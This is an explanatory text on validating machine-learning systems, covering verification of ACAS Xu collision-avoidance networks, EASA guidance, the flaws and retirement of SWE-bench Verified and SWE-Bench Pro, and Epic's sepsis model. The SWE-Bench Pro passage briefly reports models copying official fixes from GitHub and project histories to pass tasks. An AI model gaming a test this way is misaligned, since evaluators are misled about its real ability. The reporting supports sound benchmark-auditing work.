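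5. If it finds values that fit, they are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes settled all the remaining choices. They tested local robustness at five points on one network. All five were robust at $\delta = 0.025$, but two had counterexamples at 0.05. The other three were robust even at 0.1, the largest value tested. The slowest of these proofs took about four hours, while the proof for the same point at $\delta = 0.01$ took six seconds.

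Katz and colleagues also checked ten properties over wider regions of inputs. They proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead in the specified range of situations. For another property, the solver ran out of time. A third check found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Because Reluplex used arithmetic that rounds numbers, they did not claim that its proofs were guaranteed to be correct.

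Solvers have improved since then, and these networks are now a standard benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks, some of which originally took days. Rounding is still a problem because a borderline result can depend on how a computer runs the network, so the organisers had to specify the software version and a numerical tolerance for judging counterexamples.

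Even if a solver proves all ten properties, they cover only what somebody thought to write down. The table gives the required advice for every combination of steps, so a team can compare the network with the whole table.

### A list of every error

A safety net is a stored list of the inputs that a network gets wrong, with the correct answer for each. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two at the German Aerospace Center. Their use case is HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance, inspired by early prototypes of the ACAS X family. They built and used each safety net as follows:

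1. They listed every allowed combination of input values, which together form a grid.
2. They trained the networks on the whole grid.
3. They ran each network on every grid point and compared its advice with the table.
4. They stored each point where the two differed, along with the table's advice.
5. In use, the software rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the list. If the point is there, the software returns the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network's answer.

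| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Size of each network | 3 hidden layers of 100 nodes | 5 hidden layers of 100 nodes |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct on its own | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors stored (calculated) | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time to check every point (estimated) | Under 1 minute | About half an hour |
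| Total memory | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues do not publish the error counts or the checking times. The counts here are calculated from their percentages. The times are estimates based on the 20 and 46 millionths of a second per answer that they measured for the finished systems on a workstation processor.

This method has no held-out test set because the grid contains every case the network will ever receive, and the aim is for the network to memorise it. Leaving out a test set would normally be a serious mistake, because a model can memorise its training data and still fail on new cases.

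The combined system matches the table at every grid point, however bad the network is, and a worse network only makes the list longer. For VCAS, the list takes 99.4% of the memory, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB. They also report that a typical VCAS network has a much lower error rate than a typical HCAS network, so a few poor networks probably account for most of the list.

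Adelard recommends revalidating the whole model after a change, and complete checking also makes this much easier. For HCAS and VCAS, the team can retrain a network, check every point again and replace the list.

Boniol and colleagues replaced the five ACAS Xu tables with decision diagrams instead of a neural network. These diagrams work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions with the duplicate branches merged. They reproduce the advice in every entry exactly and take up about 12 MB, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. However, the diagrams store only the best advice and not the costs, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders. The final HCAS and VCAS networks also learn only the best advice, so they seem to have the same limitation. For a single intruder, exact compression looks simpler, since it makes no errors that need correcting.

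### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". The agency sets objectives for data, training and testing, and applicants must show how they meet them. Christensen and colleagues matched their evidence to eleven of these objectives. The main ones are below. LM refers to the trained model and IMP to the version installed in the system.

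| Objective | What EASA asks for | Evidence from checking every point |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A measurable limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs | The grid contains no new inputs, so the difference is zero |
| LM-10 and IMP-11 | Tests of the model against its requirements, before and after installation | A comparison with the table at every point |
| LM-12 | Stable behaviour throughout the operating conditions, including edge cases | Results for every edge case on the grid |
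| LM-13 | Robustness in adverse conditions, including unfamiliar inputs | Results for the whole grid, plus a check that detects inputs outside it |
| LM-16 | Confirmation that testing of the model is complete | An exact count of the points checked |

The match is strongest for LM-04 and LM-10. Statistical limits for LM-04 are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, as EASA acknowledges in its guidance, whereas complete checking gives an exact answer. The case for IMP-11 is good only if the team repeats the check with the software and hardware that will fly, since rounding differences could change a close decision. Detecting an input outside the grid meets only part of LM-13, because another part of the aircraft's system has to deal with that input. The matching is the researchers' own assessment, and EASA has not approved either system on this basis.

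These objectives come from guidance that EASA published in 2024. On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a new version that extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general and renumbers the objectives (EASA, 2026), but Christensen and colleagues expect their argument to still apply. In November 2025, EASA had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation (*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). In September 2026, EASA still described both the new guidance and the specifications as proposals. An industry group is also writing a process standard, ED-324, which was open for consultation in 2025.

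### Between the grid points, and errors in the table

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. HCAS divides directions into steps of 9 degrees, so the software can round an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that shifts the intruder's calculated position almost 800 feet sideways. Christensen and colleagues say that the original systems blend the values of neighbouring entries instead of rounding, so a safety net can give different advice from the original system between grid points.

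An earlier safety net from 2021 dealt with these gaps by using solvers to prove that the network agreed with the table across small boxes of the input space, and storing the table's advice for any box where the proof failed. But it covered only one pair of speeds and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation.

Exhaustive checking also assumes that the table is correct. When Boniol and colleagues tested the ten Reluplex properties on the ACAS Xu tables, several failed. The comparison is inexact because two of the properties concern scores, which the diagrams leave out, and Katz and colleagues had checked others on only one network, but the failures are real table entries. For example, one property requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but the table sometimes gives other advice if the aircraft has already been advised to turn right.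 Either the table is wrong there or the property is too simple, and an aviation expert has to decide which. Checking that the network matches the table is verification, and validation still has to establish that the table's advice prevents collisions in real flight, with imperfect sensors and pilots who take time to react.

HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real systems. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. One computer could check those in about seven hours at the rate it checked HCAS, so the method might still work, but the networks and the list of errors would be much larger.

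### Why cameras and language do not qualify

Each added input multiplies the number of grid points. With ten values per input, three inputs give 1,000 combinations and twenty give $10^{20}$. A small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 inputs with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits. Most of these images are noise, but nobody can list only the meaningful ones. No table gives the correct answer for each image either, so somebody has to label every test case.

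Solvers can still prove local robustness around a particular image. The competition run by Ladner and colleagues includes a simplified relative of SMIRK's pedestrian detector that takes images of this size. The solver has to prove that the detector still finds the same object after any small change to the pixels. The proof doesn't extend to the same pedestrian in fog or a different coat, because either would change many pixels by a large amount.

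For language, the competition uses sentences about medical advice and about whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The solver checks the small network on a region around the lists for reworded versions of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the region.

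Developers of such systems have to rely on samples, and EASA asks them to show that their data are complete and representative. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that the guidance does not specify how to measure either property. They propose numerical thresholds, which are not regulatory limits, for how closely the data should follow the expected distribution of each input. Because this approach assesses each input separately, it would be of little use for images, where a single pixel means almost nothing without the others.

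## SWE-bench Verified: making, checking and retiring an expert-labelled test set

Experts make mistakes when they label test cases, and a good test set can go out of date. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 and abandoned eighteen months later. In between, it was the standard measure of how well AI models write code.

### What a task contains

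The original SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each task is based on an issue, such as a bug report, that the project has already resolved. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue.

Hidden tests then check the change. Some fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Others pass both before and after a correct fix, so if one of these fails, the change has caused a regression. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

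The tests serve as the reference label, but the project's programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion that the model isn't shown. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning that the setting would be removed, in the exact words the programmers had agreed on while discussing the fix, so a model could repair the function correctly and still fail.

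### How 93 developers screened the tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming able to act on their own in risky ways, so a test that understated their ability was a safety problem. It recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen a random sample of 1,699 tasks. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and each developer had to pass a trial based on these before starting. Three developers then reviewed each task separately, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, or 55 per person.

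Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and, separately, on how far the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 0 or 1 meant a minor problem or none, and a 2 or 3 meant a severe one. OpenAI rejected a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem.

By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks were underspecified and 61.1% had unfair tests. In total, OpenAI rejected 68.3%, leaving about 540. It kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, and picked the others at random to reach 500. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the higher scores.

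Rejecting a task on a single bad rating is a strict rule. Suppose three reviewers make their mistakes independently. If each wrongly rejects 10% of sound tasks, together they reject about 27% of them. If each overlooks 30% of real flaws, all three overlook the same flaw only about 3% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous, but it had more tasks than it needed. A hospital that builds a test set from X-rays should not copy the rule, because the scans on which doctors disagree are often the hard ones that the system will have to handle in use, and removing them would make the test easier than real use.

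### Why OpenAI stopped using the set

By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

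The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. For example, one fix in a mathematics library had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

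The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. But the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, so three reviews per task had let through far more than 3%. Reviewers probably tend to miss the same flaws, because a test looks natural when read next to the official fix.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. The projects are public, and developers commonly train models on public code. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the official fix, so OpenAI used another model to check, for the most serious cases, that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the exact fix, including line numbers.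 Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the issue.

These transcripts prove that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. Later scores suggest that the effect could be large. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. That means it failed 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the fixes or been good at guessing from the surrounding code what the programmers would do, and we can't tell which from the score.

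### The replacement had the same problems

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages, and the fixes are longer than in SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI reported that the best model scored 23.3% when the set came out, while most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%.

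OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company audited this set too, in July 2026, and estimated that about 30% of all its tasks were broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

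Scale AI then repaired the set with another company, Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they discarded 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391, or 66% in all. This is well above OpenAI's 30%, mainly because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, which OpenAI's audit did not focus on. They also cut off internet access during the test. One model had copied official fixes from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those without access to GitHub.

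On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%, so the set is nearly useless for ranking the best models. Dan and colleagues suggest keeping it as a regression test, since a new system that fails a task all recent systems solve probably has a fault. They also picked out 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but with so few tasks, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

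No single test set has replaced SWE-bench Verified. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) based its coding index on Terminal-Bench 4.0, SWE-Atlas-QnA and DeepSWE. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that OpenAI used FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, when it launched GPT-6.2 in November. *TestJack* (2026), a study of flaws in coding benchmarks, still called SWE-bench Verified the de facto standard in October.

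### Choosing cases and writing the guide

The same steps apply to any test set that depends on expert judgement, whether the cases are programming tasks, X-rays or photographs of batteries. The team first decides how to choose cases and records its method. Checking cases that a good model fails is an efficient way to find wrong labels, but the team also needs to check a random sample of the remaining cases to estimate how many errors it has missed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried an automated audit on 34 tasks from a mixed collection, all of which people also reviewed by hand. The audit flagged 14 tasks, of which 12 were defective. The reviewers also found defects that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

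The experts then need a written labelling guide with definitions, a rating scale and examples of borderline cases. The guide should settle questions they would otherwise disagree on. The main rule for the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro was that a task must mention any behaviour its hidden tests check for, but not how the official fix achieves it.

At least two experts label each case without seeing each other's answers. They should also not see a model's answer first, because people easily talk themselves into agreeing with it. In the 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers formed their own view of each task before opening the automatic analysis.

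### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, each judge whether 100 tasks are fair:

| | Ben: fair | Ben: unfair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: fair | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Ana: unfair | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 tasks, which sounds good. But both call most tasks fair, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

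$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

By chance, both would say "fair" on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of tasks and "unfair" on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, so $p_e = 0.68$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ana and Ben's agreement is much closer to chance than "80% agreement" suggests. Of the 30 tasks that at least one of them called unfair, they agreed on only 10. If each had called half the tasks unfair, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

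Kappa has no universal pass mark. If it is low, the team should look at the 20 disagreements before labelling anything else. If most of them concern one kind of task, the guide is probably unclear about that kind, and the team should correct the guide and have both experts label those tasks again. For a scale such as OpenAI's 0 to 3, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 0 and 1.

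Kappa measures consistency, not correctness, so two experts who follow the same mistaken guide can reach 1. Buchanan and colleagues calculated it for AI models that classified the flaws in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. Two strong coding assistants reached 0.80. Cheaper models agreed reasonably well on whether a task had a flaw, but their kappa was as low as 0.21 for tasks that had broken because outside software had changed. For that category, the researchers therefore stopped relying on classifications and reran the known correct solution to see whether it still passed.

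### Settling disagreements and recording versions

Adjudication means settling the cases where experts disagree. OpenAI did not need it in 2024 because it automatically used the most severe rating. That works when the only decision is whether to discard a case. If every case needs an answer, such as tumour or no tumour, a third expert usually has to read both opinions and decide. The team should keep the original labels, because the disagreements show which cases are hard.

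Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers check the flaws that automatic audits had reported in 200 tasks, which took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. For each reported flaw, the engineers recorded whether it was real, partly real or not real, and cited the line of the file that proved it. They rejected every reported flaw in 45 tasks. If an engineer rewrote a task, a second engineer who had seen neither the original text nor the official fix had to solve it from the new text alone. The rewritten task went into the set only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

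Finally, the team gives the set a version number, a date and a list of changes. Without these, two scores may not refer to the same test. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that the original SWE-bench paper gives no version for either the tasks or the grading software. The research group Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 Verified tasks, the ones it could validate on its own computers (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). The 16 omitted tasks are 3% of the set, and leading models' scores often differ by less than that.

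Ganhotra argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that nobody should publish a score without an audit trail covering the review results, the requirements hidden in the tests and the checks for leaked answers. OpenAI released all its reviewers' labels in 2024. For its 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, it published the findings but not the label for each task, so outsiders could not simply remove the broken tasks.

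### What wrong labels do to a score

If 30 of the labels in a test of 1,000 yes-or-no cases are wrong, a system that answers every case correctly scores 97%. If an old version of a system scores 96% on this test and a new one scores 98%, the rise slightly exceeds the usual margin of error, so it looks real. But the new version can only score 98% by agreeing with at least 10 of the wrong labels.

| Score | Wrong labels the system agrees with | True accuracy |
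|---|---|---|
| 96% | None | 99% |
| 96% | All 30 | 93% |
| 98% | 10, the fewest possible | 99% |
| 98% | All 30 | 95% |

So the old version could be right 99% of the time and the new one only 95%. A drop that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible if the new version was trained on data with the same mistakes, or on the test. Adding more cases with the same error rate would not help. The team has to correct the labels, or at least stop treating differences smaller than the error rate as progress.

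An error rate of 3% is realistic. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used test sets for images, text and sound. They used a model to find suspicious labels, had people check these, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the figure was at least 6%. Larger models sometimes reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so a model can score higher while performing worse.

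Cleaning a test set can reveal model failures that bad labels had concealed. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues cleaned parts of 15 popular sets to make "platinum benchmarks", which have as few wrong or ambiguous questions as possible. Developers had considered several of these sets solved and blamed the last few errors on bad labels. After the cleaning, leading models of the time still failed some simple problems, including school arithmetic. The repair of SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, showed that most of the best models' remaining failures came from faults in the test. Until a team checks the labels, it can't know whether the remaining errors come from the model or the test.

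### Fixed, refreshed and hidden sets

If a test set never changes, a team can compare this year's model with last year's. But models may be exposed to the answers, developers gradually tune their systems to a set they reuse, and labelling errors remain. Refreshing the set avoids much of this, but a higher score may then only mean that the new cases are easier.

Even a test set that nobody edits may change in practice. Buchanan and colleagues found flaws in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had gone through extensive review before release. Twelve of the 28 had broken after release because they depended on software packages or websites that changed.

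The usual way to connect two versions is to run the same systems on both. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the 28 tasks, called the result version 2.1, and ran 19 systems on both versions. The order of the systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. But individual scores changed by up to 12 points, and some systems moved three places. On average, a system's new score was 2.1 points plus 1.04 times its old one, so an old 60% corresponds to about 64.5%. One system scored more than 7 points above this line, so the formula is too rough to convert a single score when a decision depends on it.

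A rotating set replaces some of its cases on a schedule. If it replaces a quarter every three months, each version still shares three quarters of its cases with the previous one, and the team can compare models on those. Another approach is to test each model only on cases newer than its training data. Ganhotra cites LiveCodeBench, which collects programming problems in dated batches. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra. It built an extra test from software vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026, because older ones might have been in the training data.

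A partly hidden test set has public cases, which anyone can inspect for mistakes, and private ones, which developers never receive. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, has a private part drawn from commercial code. Scale AI found that part harder from the start, so a lower score on it doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the public cases. A gap that widens from one model to the next is better evidence. If one model scores 60% on the public cases and 50% on the private ones, and its successor scores 80% and 52%, the successor's public gain probably comes more from learning those cases than from improving at the skill being tested.

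Hidden cases also have a drawback, since outsiders cannot check the labels. Ganhotra makes this complaint about the internal benchmarks that AI companies now quote in their announcements. An organisation that tests its own system could reasonably compromise by keeping the current cases private, letting an independent reviewer inspect them, and publishing each batch with its labels after retiring it.

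## The Epic sepsis model: validation at each hospital and over time

Patients, equipment and staff habits differ between hospitals and change over the years, so a hospital model has to work under varying conditions. One well-documented case is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), and early treatment saves lives.

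Epic Systems sells software that many US hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that uses each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it.

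Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but no one had independently validated it when Karandeep Singh began to look into it. Singh chaired a committee on machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system.

### Testing the alarm at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (6.6%).

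The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

Michigan's staff received an alert when the score reached 6. The paper gives the number of stays, sepsis cases, alerts and missed cases, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

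| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stayed silent, was 83%. It alerted staff to 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those alerts were right. The same figure follows from the rates:

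$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.066}{0.33 \times 0.066 + 0.17 \times 0.934} \approx 0.12$$

The first term in the denominator is the share of stays with a correct alert, and the second is the share with a false one. Most alerts are false because 93% of patients don't have sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, just 4% of alerts would be correct in a hospital where 2% of stays involve sepsis.

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff got about 38 alerts for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

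### Why Epic's figure was higher

One cause was the reference label. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan researcher called this imprecise, but accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when clinicians intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, even though clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan label relied on public health criteria, or on diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other.

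A second cause was that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics raises the score, which may then trigger an alert about a patient she is already treating. Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They kept the model, patients and label the same and changed only which predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
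|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered such a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Before those orders, the model did no better than chance. Some of this drop in performance comes from having less information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored staff orders also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's model dropped further.

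Epic objected that the 2021 study's approach was hypothetical and left out the tuning that hospitals should do before deployment, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This objection is not very convincing for the first version of the model. The study used the same threshold as Michigan's staff, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A different threshold could not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. Hospitals also could not retrain the model, because its weights were fixed.

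Other hospitals reported better results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a study by Cull and colleagues that found an AUC of 0.83 using diagnosis codes as the label, and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues consider that study prone to bias, because staff who are looking harder for sepsis also record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

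### The second version at other hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The study compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned the second version. The second version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

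To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases in each:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught (calculated) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

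If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of cases. The new version seems to work best on patients who arrive with sepsis, and less well at large referral hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses and more of them develop sepsis during their stay.

The last two rows come from a limitation of the model. In the first hour of a visit, its score is unreliable until blood count results arrive. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients get no useful warning, so the calculated figures in the last row count them as missed.

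The choice of label still matters too. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
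| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

They also repeated the test of timing. Counting only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference. But counting only those made before the first lactate test, which staff often order when they suspect sepsis, cut the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that early predictions were not significantly worse, which is hard to reconcile with this drop. Another measure of accuracy rose, though, so the two AUCs may come from rather different groups of patients.

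An AUC for whole stays can also misrepresent what a nurse experiences. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals around Boston. When they judged each stay by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The first method ignores false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alerts.

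Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts, for eight hours for example. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert can mute a later one that matters. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting in place.

### The alert surge of spring 2020

A model that works at a hospital can later stop working there. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first version's alerts around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

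Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to only about 14%. The researchers didn't measure how many of the extra alerts were correct. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) say in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many patients now had fevers caused by a virus.

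Nurses at Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient, Singh's committee turned the alerts off. The hospital later resumed using the first version of the model and replaced it with the second in late 2024.

Slower changes are harder for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the 2008 to 2010 period.

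### Designing scheduled revalidation

A hospital needs a baseline to detect a decline in a model's performance. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a new model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, as the Mass General Brigham and Boston-area tests did. After launch, the hospital repeats the measurements on a schedule. The plan below is an example for a hospital group with sepsis in about 3% of stays, and its limits are illustrative.

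| Check | What to track | When | Sepsis cases needed | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input mix | Age, ward, diagnoses, missing tests, share of patients with an alert | Weekly | None | Investigate if alerts reach 1.5 times their usual share |
| Accuracy | Cases caught, alerts that are right, warning time, calibration | Every three months | 100 or more | Pause if too few alerts are right to justify the work |
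| Groups | Missed cases and false alerts by age, sex, race and ward | Yearly | 100 per group if possible | Change the threshold or stop use for that group |
| After a change | All of the above | Before relying on the alerts again | 100 or more | Keep the model silent until it passes |

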